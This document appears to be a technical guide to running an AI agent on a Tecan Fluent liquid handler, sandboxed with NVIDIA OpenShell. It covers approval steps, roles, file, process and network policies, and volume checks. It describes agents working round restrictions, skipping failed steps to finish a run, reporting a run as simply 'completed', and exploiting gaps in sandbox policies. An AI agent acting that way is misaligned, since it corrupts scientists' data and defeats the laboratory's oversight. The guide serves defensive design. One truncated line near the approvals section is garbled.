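The checking software also has faults. In version 3.9, the context check gives no warning if a user tries to use 10 µL tips on the 96-channel head with a plate in a low holder, and the error appears only during the run. *FluentControl Revision History* (Huber, 2026) lists faults that Tecan has already corrected. In one, an arm crashed into a stack of tips while PathFinder was guiding it. In another, a command for the 96-channel head moved the wrong volume if the user entered it as a floating-point number,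 such as 100.0. Programs often write numbers this way where a person would type 100, so agents may run into bugs that people rarely trigger. Tecan asks users to check their methods and do test runs after any upgrade.

### Approving the run

Tecan describes no approval step, so a laboratory has to design its own. It fits naturally after the simulation and before the robot moves, and it involves two checks. The scientist who made the request can check the protocol at her desk. Someone at the instrument has to check the deck, because Tecan warns users to run a script only if the worktable view and the deck match exactly. In a small laboratory, one person may do both.

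Synthace's process for running workflows on the Fluent already has a good place for the second judgement. In Synthace's *Executing miniaturized purification workflows on the Tecan Fluent*, a user simulates the workflow and sends it to the PC connected to the robot. Someone at that PC can preview where the labware goes and how much liquid to load, and then has to press start. An agent could do everything up to that point and leave the last step unchanged.

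For the dilution, the person approving the protocol should see:

- the scientist's request in her own words, beside the plan, because the agent may have misunderstood it
- the final volume and concentration in every column, ending with 100 µL at 1/2048
- a map of the deck with the name and amount of each liquid, including at least 8.8 mL of the correct diluent plus the dead volume, and the number of tips
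- the simulation's warnings, the instrument configuration it used, and any checks it skipped
- every change since the last version that somebody approved.

Ordinary software should generate the protocol summary from the actual commands. If the agent writes the summary, it may describe the protocol the agent meant to write, and the reader won't see the mistake.

The approval also has to apply to one fixed version. If an agent changes the mixing step after the scientist has signed off, even to improve it, nobody has approved the resulting protocol. FluentControl has a function for this called Method Approval. A senior user releases a method, and operators can run only released methods. If anyone later edits a script, liquid class or piece of labware in the method, it loses its released status until someone releases it again.

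Method Approval works only if the laboratory gives the agent the right kind of account. In the 2023 manual, a single permission covers both running unapproved methods and approving them, and the "Key Operator" role has it by default. An agent with that role could write a protocol, approve it and run it. The "Operator" role is safer, but it can still issue single commands to the robot outside any method. The laboratory can create a new role that lets the agent run methods and do nothing else. If the laboratory switches off user administration, everybody has administrator rights, presumably including the agent.

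Execution channels leave another gap, because releasing a method covers only the commands saved in it, not those the agent later sends through a channel. A scientist could release a method that does little more than open a channel, and the agent could then send any commands through it. For methods that use channels, the laboratory needs its own program between the agent and the API that accepts only the list of commands a person has approved. The program should also check the variables, since the agent can set them after the method has started.

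Huber reports that FluentControl versions before 3.8 could automatically approve an imported script, so laboratories with older software should also check for this.

A person who approves thirty identical dilution requests a day will soon stop reading them. If scientists have validated a method and its variables stay within a tested range, it seems reasonable to approve the protocol once and check only the deck before each run. A new protocol should get the full review.

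### The run and its data

For the first real run, with coloured water on the deck, FluentControl can pause before every step so a technician can watch each movement. After that, the agent starts the method through the API and follows its progress.

The agent's hardest decisions come when something goes wrong. FluentControl normally shows an error message with a few options, and the API lets an outside program read the message and respond. If the arm loses a tip, the user can abort the run or disable that channel for the current pipetting sequence and carry on. If the gripper drops a plate, the user can abort or choose "ignore and continue".

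An agent told to finish a run has a reason to continue after an error. Suppose the third channel loses its tip between columns 6 and 7, and the agent disables that channel and carries on. The other seven samples are fine, but columns 7 to 12 of the third row receive no sample. Unless the error record stays with the data, somebody may conclude that the sample was too weak to detect.

A sensible rule is to let the agent pause the run or retry a failed step once, but let only a person choose an option that skips a step. FluentControl has a separate permission for ignoring unhandled errors, which the agent's role shouldn't include. The program that passes the agent's commands to the API can block the other risky responses. Samples warm up and evaporate during a pause, so the alert has to reach someone who can get to the machine.

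An agent can end a run by mistake if it confuses two commands. Sending "abort" through an execution channel ends the entire run, whereas "finish" closes only that channel and lets the rest of the method complete. People can also interrupt the run by opening the front panel, which stops the arms. FluentControl then reports the run as "completed with warnings", because the interruption may have affected incubation times or pipetting. If the agent tells the scientist only that the run "completed", the scientist won't know about these possible effects.

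While the method runs, the agent can query FluentControl for the volume in any well. The figure appears to be a running total that the software calculates from the commands, so it may be 100 µL for a well that a blocked tip never filled. Tecan makes the user responsible for manually checking the pipetted volumes after the run.

A plate reader gives better evidence. If the technician runs the dilution with dye, the signal should halve with each column until it is too faint to distinguish from the background. A row that suddenly drops to nothing points to a failed transfer, and a row that falls slightly too fast suggests the tips are delivering too little. For real samples, the agent needs the readings together with the intended concentration of each well and every error from the run. Otherwise it will fit a curve through the third row as if all twelve wells contained sample.

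## Containing the agent on its computer

A person who approves a protocol relies on the agent to send the protocol's commands the way the laboratory intended. But the agent can usually also read files and write and run scripts on its computer. For example, while trying to clear an error, it might edit a protocol template in the laboratory's shared folder. No liquid would have moved, so nobody would have a reason to check, but the next scientist to open the template would start from the edited version.

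### Instructions, guardrails and outside limits

The simplest protection is an instruction in the agent's prompt not to edit the templates, but this works only as long as the model follows it.

A guardrail is a check that a developer builds into the agent's loop of reading, deciding and acting. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, for example, is an open-source library that can check the text going into a language model, the text coming out, and the model's calls to tools. It could block a request to edit a template, but it only checks the steps that pass through it. If the agent writes a Python script to tidy up a folder, the guardrail might check the script and find nothing wrong, but it wouldn't then check each file that the script changes.

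The operating system can control access to each of those files. If it gives the agent's programs read-only access to the templates, any attempt to change one fails, whatever its purpose and whether it comes from the agent itself or from a script the agent wrote earlier.

When NVIDIA introduced OpenShell on 16 March 2026, it warned about agents with full system access whose only guardrails run in the same process they guard. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have useful guardrails of this kind. OpenShell runs the whole agent, guardrails included, inside limits that the model's output can't change. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) found that in most of the reported cases, Claude worked around the restrictions it met instead of stopping.

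Limits enforced outside the agent can't catch a wrong volume, but a guardrail that reads the file might. It makes sense to use the prompt and guardrails for questions of content, and the operating system to block actions the agent must never take.

NVIDIA also writes that even a compromised agent can't override OpenShell's limits. That holds only if OpenShell and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) have no serious faults and the operator writes sensible rules.

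### The parts of OpenShell

An operator creates a sandbox by sending a request to the gateway, which manages all the sandboxes and their policies. The gateway passes the request to a compute driver, which creates the sandbox on a particular kind of infrastructure, such as Docker. Each sandbox has its own supervisor, a trusted program that runs outside it. All of the agent's outbound connections go through the supervisor, which checks them against the policy and keeps the real passwords and keys away from the agent.

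The agent program runs in the sandbox, but the language model usually runs on another server. OpenShell blocks all connections to models by default, so the operator has to permit one before the agent can do anything useful.

Another component, the policy prover, checks a policy against the maximum permissions that the organisation has set. According to NVIDIA, it uses formal logic either to show that the policy stays within that limit or to find a specific action that exceeds it. For example, if a laboratory rules that no agent may change files on its results server, the prover should detect any later proposed policy that would allow this indirectly. It can only check permissions that its model includes, so a person still needs to read the policy.

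NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about where the supervisor runs. *How OpenShell Works*, an older page, puts it inside the sandbox. In October, NVIDIA (2026) described it as completely separate from the sandbox, and the current security guide also treats it as a trusted component on the other side of a boundary. Reviewers should use the newer description, because a supervisor inside the sandbox would have much less separating it from the agent.

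### What happens before the agent starts

That guide, NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, gives the order in which OpenShell applies its protections:

1. The compute driver prepares the sandbox's outer boundary and an ordinary user account for the agent.
2. A startup program inside the sandbox checks that it has no administrator powers and that the kernel supports the required protections.
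3. The startup program blocks a first group of dangerous requests to the kernel. It then prepares a launcher that passes the network limits on to everything it starts.
4. The supervisor verifies the boundary and permits the launch.
5. The new process turns off core dumps, the copies of a program's memory that Linux can save after a crash. These could contain confidential data.
6. The process applies the file limits.
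7. It applies the remaining limits on kernel requests and only then starts the agent.

The agent's code starts only after the limits are in place, so it never runs without them. The limits also apply to any program the agent later writes or starts.

OpenShell limits the agent's file access with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts which files a program can read or change. It applies the limits in two layers. The first is a baseline that hides OpenShell's private files from the agent, and the sandbox won't start without it. The second is the operator's policy, which lists the folders the agent may only read and those where it may also write. The agent can't open anything outside the listed folders.

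By default, the agent can read the system folders but can't change them, so it can't replace the programs and security certificates that the sandbox relies on. It can write to its working folder and the temporary folder. OpenShell rejects a policy that would make the whole disk writable. For the serial dilution, an operator could add the folder of protocol templates to the read-only list. The agent would save its draft in the working folder, and a person or a separate program would copy the approved version out.

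The process limits restrict what a running program can do to the rest of the system. The agent runs under an ordinary account, and OpenShell rejects any policy that would run it as "root", the Linux administrator. The operator should create an account just for the agent, because Linux identifies accounts by number, and an agent that shares a number with another user may get that user's access to files on a shared disk.

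Seccomp, another Linux kernel feature, filters system calls, which are the requests programs make to the kernel. OpenShell uses it to stop the agent from attaching disks, adding code to the kernel or reading another program's memory. A script that calculates dilutions needs none of these abilities. The operator can't switch the filter off, which may annoy developers because many debuggers rely on system calls it blocks.

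### Choosing where and how to run the sandbox

OpenShell supports four compute drivers:

| Driver | What separates the agent from the computer | How it blocks direct network traffic | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | A container, which shares the computer's kernel | The container has no network | A single machine |
| Podman | A container that runs without an administrator-level service | The container has no network | A Linux workstation |
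| Kubernetes | A container on a cluster of machines | Rules that the cluster has to enforce | Several teams sharing computers |
| Virtual machine | A simulated computer with its own kernel | The virtual machine has no network device | Work that needs stronger separation |

In the first two cases and the last, the sandbox can still send requests to the supervisor through a private channel that isn't part of the network.

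For one robot, Podman on a dedicated Linux machine seems a good default. Docker is also reasonable, particularly if the laboratory's IT staff already use it. A virtual machine adds protection against kernel faults that would let the agent escape its container, so it is worth the extra setup on a computer that also holds patient data. Kubernetes makes little sense unless the institution already has a cluster and staff to maintain it.

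NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* explains that if nobody chooses a driver, the gateway looks for Kubernetes, then Podman, then Docker. It never selects the virtual machine driver automatically. The operator should therefore name the driver in the gateway's configuration file.

The same page warns that bind mounts, which make a folder on the host computer appear inside the sandbox, can undo OpenShell's file limits. They are off by default. A safer way to provide the templates is to copy them into a Docker or Podman volume, a separate storage area that the sandbox can mount as read-only.

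The operator also chooses how strictly OpenShell applies the file rules in the policy. The default setting, `best_effort`, may skip a rule for a folder that isn't available, record a high-severity warning and start the agent anyway. With `hard_requirement`, OpenShell refuses to start the agent unless it can apply the whole policy. Neither setting weakens the compulsory baseline.

A laboratory should use `hard_requirement` for an agent that can reach a robot. A misspelt folder name will then probably stop the agent from starting, but somebody will fix that within minutes, whereas a warning in a log may go unread for weeks.

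OpenShell fixes the file and process limits when it creates the sandbox. If a scientist wants the agent to read another folder, the operator has to copy out any work worth keeping, destroy the sandbox and create a new one. Nobody can loosen the file rules on a running agent, even under deadline pressure. Network rules and credentials can change while the agent runs.

NVIDIA leaves the choice of language model to the agent program instead of making it one of the fixed settings, so somebody could switch models without creating a new sandbox. A laboratory that tested one model before letting it run protocols needs its own way to keep that model in place.

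### What the operator has to verify

On Kubernetes, the operator has to check that the cluster blocks direct connections. OpenShell relies on Kubernetes network policies, which the cluster's network plugin has to enforce. Some plugins don't, and Kubernetes will store a policy even if nothing enforces it.

It is better to test the network policy from an ordinary container with the same labels as a sandbox than from inside a sandbox, where OpenShell's other controls should block the connection anyway. Kubernetes uses labels to decide which containers a policy covers. The container should fail to connect to a machine that the policy doesn't allow. The same container without the labels should succeed, which shows that the machine was reachable. NVIDIA also advises restricting who can change the network policies and the labels.

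OpenShell leaves another useful Kubernetes protection, user namespaces, off by default. They map the administrator account inside a container to an account without administrator rights outside it, so a program that escaped from the container could do less damage. They require Kubernetes 1.33 or later and fairly recent supporting software. NVIDIA hasn't verified that they work with its own software for sharing graphics processors (GPUs), but a laboratory whose language model runs elsewhere doesn't need a GPU in the sandbox.

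The gateway needs protection too, whichever driver the laboratory uses, because it manages the policies. Operators log in to it with certificates or an identity service. Their certificates should never be inside a sandbox, where the agent might use one to act as an operator.

Before connecting a robot, the operator can run a few harmless tests in the sandbox. Creating a file in the template folder should fail, and so should opening a file outside the permitted folders. The command `whoami` should not print "root". Saving a file in the working folder should succeed. This last test is needed because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass the others. The tests are worth repeating after each update.

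### Where the sandbox sits in the laboratory

Tecan's FluentControl runs on Windows, while OpenShell's file and process limits depend on Linux. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists Windows support as experimental. That support relies on Docker Desktop and WSL 2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. One computer could in principle run both FluentControl and OpenShell, but there are good reasons to give the agent a separate Linux machine.

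Besides the experimental support, there are three reasons to give the agent its own machine. On a shared computer, an agent that uses up the memory could slow down the software that controls the robot's arms. OpenShell also needs frequent updates, and each one would change a computer that the laboratory may have validated for its work. Finally, the operator can restart a separate machine without touching the instrument's PC.

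The Linux machine needs kernel version 6.2 or later, or an older kernel to which the distribution's maintainers have added the equivalent Landlock features. Debian 12 comes with version 6.1, so it just misses, while Ubuntu 24.04 comes with 6.8. The command `uname -r` prints the version. The surest test is to create a sandbox, because OpenShell won't start one without the Landlock features it needs. (The *Support Matrix* describes Landlock only as recommended, but the newer security guide requires it.)

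A possible arrangement for a Fluent, as an illustration and not Tecan's own design, would be:

| Computer | Operating system | What runs on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist's laptop | Any | A browser or terminal for sending requests |
| Agent machine | Linux | The gateway, the supervisor and the sandbox with the agent |
| Simulation PC | Windows | FluentControl with its 3D simulator and no robot |
| Instrument PC | Windows | FluentControl, the robot's connection, and a small program that receives the agent's commands |

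NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design, published in June, also keeps the agent off the laptop. People use their own computers to see and direct the agent's work, while the agent runs in a managed environment with consistent rules. In a laboratory, this also keeps the agent from stopping when somebody closes a laptop.

The separate machine doesn't have to be powerful if the language model runs on a server elsewhere. A small laboratory could also skip the simulation PC and run simulations on the instrument PC between real runs, but then a mistake in the settings could send a test protocol to the real robot.

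The small program on the instrument PC runs outside the sandbox, so OpenShell can control whether the agent connects to it, but can't limit what the program does to the Windows computer. If the program offers a function for saving any file anywhere, the agent can use it to change FluentControl's files, and Landlock on the Linux machine won't prevent this. The program should offer only the functions that the agent needs, and run under a Windows account with few permissions.

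A shared folder can cause the same problem. If somebody connects the instrument PC's data folder to the Linux machine and passes it into the sandbox with write access, the agent can change the folder's files directly.

With two computers, a run can also depend on the network connection between them. If the agent only starts an existing method, FluentControl can finish it even if the connection fails. But if the agent sends commands one at a time, a cable that comes loose at column 6 would leave the dilution half finished while the samples warm up. Restarting the sandbox then could have the same effect, so operators should update it only when the robot is idle.

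Tecan hasn't disclosed where the sandbox runs in its system. It could be on a computer beside the robot, on a server in the building, or in the cloud, where Tecan already runs Introspect. A customer should ask, because a cloud sandbox would need a way to send commands from the internet into the laboratory, which the customer's IT department may not allow.

### Version, licence and maturity

OpenShell has changed quickly. NVIDIA described version 0.0.36 as alpha software for one developer with one environment, and warned users to expect rough edges. *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* (Blanco, 2026) dates the release of version 0.1.0 to 28 September. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists version 0.1.7, from 3 November, as the newest release.

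NVIDIA now advertises a "stable release cadence" for the 0.1 series, but this refers to the timing of releases, and an update can still break a working system. Since version 0.1.6, a gateway won't start unless the operator has configured a way to authenticate users. This is a sensible change, but it could surprise a laboratory that updates just before a run. Version 0.1.7 changed the audit log's format, which can break software written to read the old one.

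Staying on an old version can leave security flaws unfixed. *CVE-2026-65091*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software faults, describes a flaw in versions up to 0.0.33, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. A malicious gateway could have used it to run commands, alter data or expose information. A laboratory should therefore install a specific version, record which one, test each update on a spare machine, and limit how long it delays security fixes.

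OpenShell has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. It comes without a warranty, so a laboratory that wants someone to be responsible for fixing problems needs a support contract. Tecan hasn't said whether its support will cover OpenShell.

CNCF's *OpenShell* (2026) places the project two stages below "graduated", the foundation's label for software it considers stable and ready for production. A research laboratory can reasonably use OpenShell now if it tests its own installation. In a clinical laboratory, OpenShell is better used as an extra layer of protection around an agent that already has little authority.

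## Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent that works with a liquid handler may need only two connections, one to a language model and one to the program that passes commands to the robot. The operator must allow each in the policy.

### How OpenShell decides on a connection

When a program in the sandbox tries to reach another computer, the supervisor looks for a policy entry that matches the host (the destination's name), the port (a numbered channel on that host) and the program making the connection, and refuses the connection if it finds none. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that the destination and the program have to match in the same entry. If one entry lets program A reach the model and another lets program B reach the robot, A still can't reach the robot.

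The supervisor checks a program's contents as well as its name. The first time it checks a listed program, OpenShell records a digest of the file, a kind of fingerprint calculated from its contents. If the file changes later, OpenShell refuses its connections, so somebody has to restart the sandbox's runtime after a legitimate update. The digest can't show that the first version was genuine, so the operator should list only programs in folders where the agent can't write. Otherwise the agent could put its own program at a listed path before anything else had used it.

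The program check also allows more than it appears to. OpenShell accepts a connection if the list includes the calling program, the program that started it, or the one that started that. If the agent's main program is listed, any tool it launches can therefore reach the robot too. When a Python script connects, the calling program is the Python interpreter, so a policy that lists `/usr/bin/python3` admits every Python script in the sandbox, including any the agent writes.

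Once a connection is open, request rules can limit what the agent sends through it. For an ordinary web service, a rule can specify the method, such as GET to read or POST to send, and the path, the part of the address after the host name. For an MCP server, a rule can specify the MCP method and the name of the tool. The supervisor has to read the requests to apply these rules, so it decrypts the traffic. To do this, it uses a certificate authority that OpenShell creates for each sandbox and configures the programs inside to trust.

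Request rules apply only if the operator sets the endpoint's `protocol` field, which refers to the network protocol. If the field is missing, the agent can use any method and path on that host. NVIDIA lists omitting it as a common mistake.

### How the agent uses a key it doesn't have

The instrument server and the model service will probably each require a key. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the operator stores the real key on the gateway in a record called a provider. The provider's profile lists the hosts, ports and paths where the key may go. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds only a placeholder for the key, such as `openshell:resolve:env:INSTRUMENT_TOKEN`.

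A request that needs the key then goes through four steps:

1. The agent puts the placeholder in the request, as if it were the real key.
2. The supervisor checks the request against the network rules.
3. It checks that the key's profile covers this host, port and path.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

The second and third steps are independent. Allowing a host in the policy doesn't allow any key to be sent there, and listing a host in a profile doesn't normally open a connection to it. However, if the gateway setting `providers_v2_enabled` is on, each attached profile adds its own network rules, so the rules in force may allow more than the policy file the operator wrote. The command `openshell policy get <name> --full` prints all the rules in force.

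An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing its key gets only a placeholder, which is useless outside the sandbox. The placeholder doesn't protect the robot, though, because the agent can still use the real key at the authorised endpoint for anything the request rules allow.

The real key can still leak back into the sandbox. OpenShell replaces placeholders in outgoing requests but doesn't edit the responses. If the instrument server includes the request's headers in an error message, as some software does when debugging is on, the agent will receive the key. The operator can check for this by sending the server a faulty request with a made-up key and reading the reply.

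### A policy for the dilution

Tecan has published no OpenShell policy, so the one below is an illustration with invented host, program and tool names. It shows only the network part of the policy file, which would also contain the limits on file access and processes.

```yaml
version: 1
network_policies:
  model_service:
    endpoints:
      - host: models.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
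        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /v1/chat/completions
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/lab-agent
  instrument_server:
    endpoints:
      - host: fluent.lab.example
        port: 443
        path: /mcp
        protocol: mcp
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: initialize
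          - allow:
              method: notifications/initialized
          - allow:
              method: tools/list
          - allow:
              method: tools/call
              tool:
                any: [read_status, simulate_protocol, run_protocol]
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/tool-bridge
```

All the fields follow NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. The first entry lets the agent's main program send requests to one address at the model service. The second lets a small program called `tool-bridge` pass the agent's tool calls to the instrument server. That entry's first two rules allow the messages that open an MCP session, the third lets the agent ask which tools exist, and the last allows calls to only three tools.

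Both programs have to be compiled, since OpenShell would identify a Python script only as Python. Many agents have MCP built in and wouldn't need `tool-bridge`. For those agents, the operator would list `lab-agent` in both entries, and anything the agent starts could contact the instrument server. The request rules would still apply, so using `tool-bridge` adds only modest protection.

The instrument server probably has a private address on the laboratory network. OpenShell permits connections to a private address if the policy gives the exact host name, as it does here. The operator could also add the instrument PC's address to the `allowed_ips` field, so that the connection would fail if the host name resolved to a different machine.

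Keys are stored in providers, not in the policy. Each of the two services would have its own provider, with a profile that covers only that service. NVIDIA's *Set Up MCP Servers* describes much the same arrangement for NemoClaw, a setup for running agents in OpenShell. NemoClaw keeps the keys in a provider outside the sandbox and generates a policy with explicit rules for MCP methods.

The operator has to load this policy as a whole file with `openshell policy set`, because `openshell policy update`, the quicker command for small changes, doesn't accept MCP endpoints. By default, OpenShell holds at most 65,536 bytes of an MCP request for inspection, so a tool call that contains a long protocol may need a higher limit.

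### Five requests

Suppose the agent makes five requests while working on the dilution. The log entries below are shortened and follow the formats in NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*. That guide has no example of an MCP call or a misdirected key, so the actual wording of the first two entries and the last may differ.

| Request | Result | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| `tool-bridge` calls `simulate_protocol` on the instrument server | The call goes through | `HTTP:POST [INFO] ALLOWED POST https://fluent.lab.example/mcp [policy:instrument_server]` |
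| `tool-bridge` calls a fourth tool, `edit_liquid_class` | The agent gets a "403 Forbidden" error | `HTTP:POST [MED] DENIED POST https://fluent.lab.example/mcp [policy:instrument_server] [reason:l7 deny]` |
| The agent starts `curl`, a common download and upload program, to send results to an unlisted host | OpenShell refuses the connection and no data leaves | `NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/curl -> files.example.net:443 [policy:-] [reason:no matching policy]` |
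| The agent starts `curl` to contact the instrument server directly | OpenShell refuses the connection | `NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/curl -> fluent.lab.example:443 [reason:binary '/usr/bin/curl' not allowed]` |
| `lab-agent` sends the placeholder for the instrument's key to the model service, in a header | The agent gets a 403 error and the real key stays on OpenShell's side | `HTTP:POST [MED] DENIED POST https://models.example.com/v1/chat/completions [reason:credential_endpoint_mismatch]`, plus a separate security finding |

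The first entry shows only that OpenShell let the call through. The simulation may still have failed, and the log would look the same.

In the second, "l7" is short for layer 7, the networking term for the content of requests. All the tools share one web address, so if the entry contains nothing more, readers can't tell which tool the agent tried to use. A laboratory should make a forbidden call on its own installation and check what the log records.

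The agent may well have learned of `edit_liquid_class` from the server itself. OpenShell checks the agent's messages against the MCP rules but not the server's replies, so when the agent asks which tools exist, the reply can list all of them, including forbidden ones. If no agent should ever use a tool, it is better to remove it from the server.

The reason in the third entry can vary. NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* gives `transparent_tcp_policy_denied` for the same kind of refusal. Software that monitors the log should therefore look for `DENIED` and ignore the exact reason.

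The fourth request fails because the instrument server's entry lists neither `curl` nor `lab-agent`, the agent program that started it. If the agent used `curl` to contact the model service instead, the connection would succeed, because the model service's entry lists `lab-agent` and `curl` inherits its access.

For the fifth, the wrong host must be one the policy allows, because OpenShell would block a placeholder sent to an unlisted host before checking keys. OpenShell leaves both the key and the placeholder out of the security finding, so neither can leak through the log.

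An agent can also include a placeholder in a request to the model service by accident. A developer might ask the agent why a login fails, and the agent might print its environment variables to find out. The printout becomes part of the conversation, which the agent sends to the model with its next request. OpenShell rejects a request whose body contains a placeholder unless the operator has turned on replacement for request bodies. The agent could not continue until somebody removed the printout from the conversation. Turning on replacement would be a bad fix, because OpenShell could then insert the model service's real key into the text.

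Older versions of OpenShell may handle the fifth request differently. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Providers v2* still listed restricting keys to particular endpoints as future work. A version from that time could have replaced the placeholder with the instrument's real key and sent it to the model service. A laboratory can test its own version by giving the provider a made-up key and sending the placeholder to a permitted test server that the profile doesn't cover.

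### Mistakes an operator can make

If someone deletes the line `enforcement: enforce` from the instrument server's entry, the policy still loads, but the entry falls back to the default, audit mode. In this mode, OpenShell logs a request that breaks a rule but lets it pass, whereas enforce mode blocks it. The call to `edit_liquid_class` would therefore reach the server. Audit mode affects only request rules, so attempts to use the unlisted host, the unlisted program or the misdirected key would still fail.

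NVIDIA gives audit mode as the default for inspected traffic in general, and the schema has no exception for MCP, so the default covers MCP too. The July version of NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware* describes a related case, in which other software has altered an MCP call so that it breaks a rule. In audit mode, OpenShell logs the violation and lets the call proceed.

NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode and switching to enforce mode after checking the rules against the log, because untested rules can stop an agent from doing its job. That is sensible for a web service, where a stray request is usually harmless, but audit mode would also let through a forbidden call to a liquid handler, which could waste samples before anyone reads the log. The laboratory can run the audit stage with the instrument server connected to the simulation PC, then switch to enforce mode before connecting the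 robot.

An operator can also lose the protection of the MCP rules by turning on `mcp.allow_all_known_mcp_methods` without listing any rules, which lets the agent call every tool on the server. A developer might do this to get a failing connection working and forget to turn the option off.

#### Approving new endpoints

When the agent tries to reach an unlisted host, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to the operator, who can approve it. With the optional Policy Advisor feature, the agent also gets an error message with instructions to propose the narrowest rule that would help and to try again once an operator has approved it.

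This is convenient while a developer is working out what the agent needs. It is also dangerous, because an approval lasts much longer than the problem it solved. Suppose the agent needs a reagent's data sheet from a supplier's website on Monday, and the operator approves the site. The agent can still send data there on Friday, even if the sandbox has restarted. The approval disappears when somebody removes the rule by hand, or destroys the sandbox and creates a new one.

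OpenShell records each approval and the exact policy change in the sandbox's log, so a weekly review could catch forgotten approvals. A stricter solution is to make the policy global, which applies it to every sandbox on the gateway and rejects changes to individual sandboxes. This suits a gateway that serves one robot. A larger organisation could use the method in NVIDIA's *Gateway Interceptors*, where a separate service applies an approved policy to new sandboxes and rejects attempts to weaken it.

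For an agent that can start real runs, I would be wrong to approve anything on request; -->

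## Checking volumes, materials and hazards

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 µL wherever the plan for the serial dilution calls for 100 µL, then sends the protocol to the robot through `run_protocol`, a tool that the policy allows. A well in a standard 96-well plate holds less than 400 µL, so column 2 overflows when the robot adds the diluent, and some may run into the samples in column 1.

In another version, the amount of diluent is correct, but the robot moves only 10 µL from each column to the next. Nothing fails physically, but adding 10 µL of sample to 100 µL of diluent dilutes it 11-fold instead of twofold, and the error grows with every step. If V is the volume transferred and D the volume of diluent, column n ends at (V / (V + D))ⁿ⁻¹ of the starting concentration.

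| Column | Intended concentration | Concentration with 10 µL transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/1331 |
| 8 | 1/128 | about 1/19,500,000 |
| 12 | 1/2048 | about 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |

If the sample started at one micromole per litre, each well in column 12 would contain about 200 molecules instead of 29 billion. The plate would still look almost normal. If the robot also discarded 10 µL from column 12 at the end, each well in columns 2 to 12 would hold the correct 100 µL, and only the wells in column 1 would be wrong, holding 190 µL instead of 100 µL.

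OpenShell would let both versions through, because NVIDIA's policy rules for MCP can match a tool's name but not the volumes in the call. The laboratory needs other checks, and few of them catch both mistakes:

| Check | Available on Tecan's Fluent? | 1,000 µL version | 10 µL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the instrument server | The laboratory has to write them | Stops it | Stops it only if the server calculates concentrations |
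| A tool that runs only approved protocols | Yes, using Method Approval | Stops it if the volumes are fixed | Stops it if the volumes are fixed |
| Labware definitions and liquid-level detection | Yes, depending on the arm | Stops it when a source runs short | Misses it |
| Barcodes | Yes, with optional scanners | Misses it | Misses it |
| Control wells | The laboratory has to add them | Reveals it after the spill | Reveals it after the run |
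| Front-panel interlock | Yes | Helps if somebody sees the spill | Misses it |

### Limits on the commands

The instrument server, the small program that receives the agent's commands, can refuse any command that would overfill a well. This stops the 1,000 µL version before the robot moves. A minimum-volume check wouldn't stop the 10 µL version, because 10 µL is an ordinary volume for a liquid handler and the right one for a tenfold dilution into 90 µL.

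To catch the 10 µL mistake, the server has to calculate what the commands would produce. It can track the volume and concentration in every well after each transfer, then compare the final results with the request. It would find a concentration of 1/11 in column 2 instead of the 1/2 the scientist wanted, and refuse the run. The same calculation would probably have caught GPT-5's unit error at Ginkgo, which left a whole plate with nothing but glucose and ribose.

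The expected dilution should come from the request the scientist approved. If the agent supplies both the volumes and the expected result, it may make the same mistake in both.

A tool that runs only approved protocols with fixed volumes rules out both faults, unless the person who approved the protocol missed them. If the agent can set the transfer volume, the server also has to limit the range of volumes it accepts.

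Even when a value is correct, it may not reach the robot unchanged. Tecan's *Fluent Operating Manual* (2025) lists several risks, including software errors that set a variable to the wrong value, numbers that FluentControl formats or converts wrongly, and failed attempts to set a variable through the API. It tells users to validate the sources, destinations and ranges of each application's variables. Decimal points are one likely cause of errors. On a Windows PC with German settings, some programs read "10.0" as 100, because German uses the full stop to separate thousands. The instrument server can guard against this by reading each variable back after setting it and refusing to start if the two values differ.

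The server could also check the room's temperature and humidity. Tecan specifies 20 to 25 °C and 30 to 60% relative humidity for pipetting. In drier air, static electricity can leave droplets hanging from the tips or cause spraying. If an agent starts a run at night, the heating or air conditioning may be off, with no technician there to notice.

### What a Fluent can detect during a run

The eight-channel arm that would normally do this dilution can detect a liquid's surface. ICCB-Longwood, a screening facility at Harvard, recommends the arm for serial dilutions in *Tecan Fluent*.

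Tecan's *Calculation of an available and dead volume in FluentControl™* explains how the software turns that detection into a volume. FluentControl calculates the "detected volume" from the arm's height when the tip touches the liquid and the well's dimensions in the labware definition. It then subtracts the dead volume to get the "available volume". Tips typically stop 0.5 mm above the bottom of the well, so a flat well with a floor of 32 mm² would have a dead volume of about 16 µL.

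If the command specifies more than that, FluentControl reports "Not enough liquid", as Tecan's *Troubleshooting Liquid level detection errors* describes. In the 1,000 µL version, the trough contains a little over 8.8 mL, and filling column 2 uses 8 mL. The error should therefore appear when the robot returns for column 3, but by then column 2 has overflowed. If the agent got only the transfers between columns wrong, the error would appear earlier, because column 1 contains just 200 µL. The 10 µL version never triggers the error, because every well contains more than enough liquid.

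This error concerns the well the robot draws from. A laboratory should use coloured water to test whether its version of FluentControl also stops the robot from overfilling the well that receives the liquid.

FluentControl can detect some physical faults that no calculation would find, such as a blocked tip or a tip that unexpectedly loses contact with the liquid while drawing it up. These checks also produce errors, because foam, droplets on a tip and static electricity can disturb the signal. If the labware definition has the wrong dimensions, the tip may move down more slowly than the liquid's surface and draw in air, or move down too fast and cause a spill.

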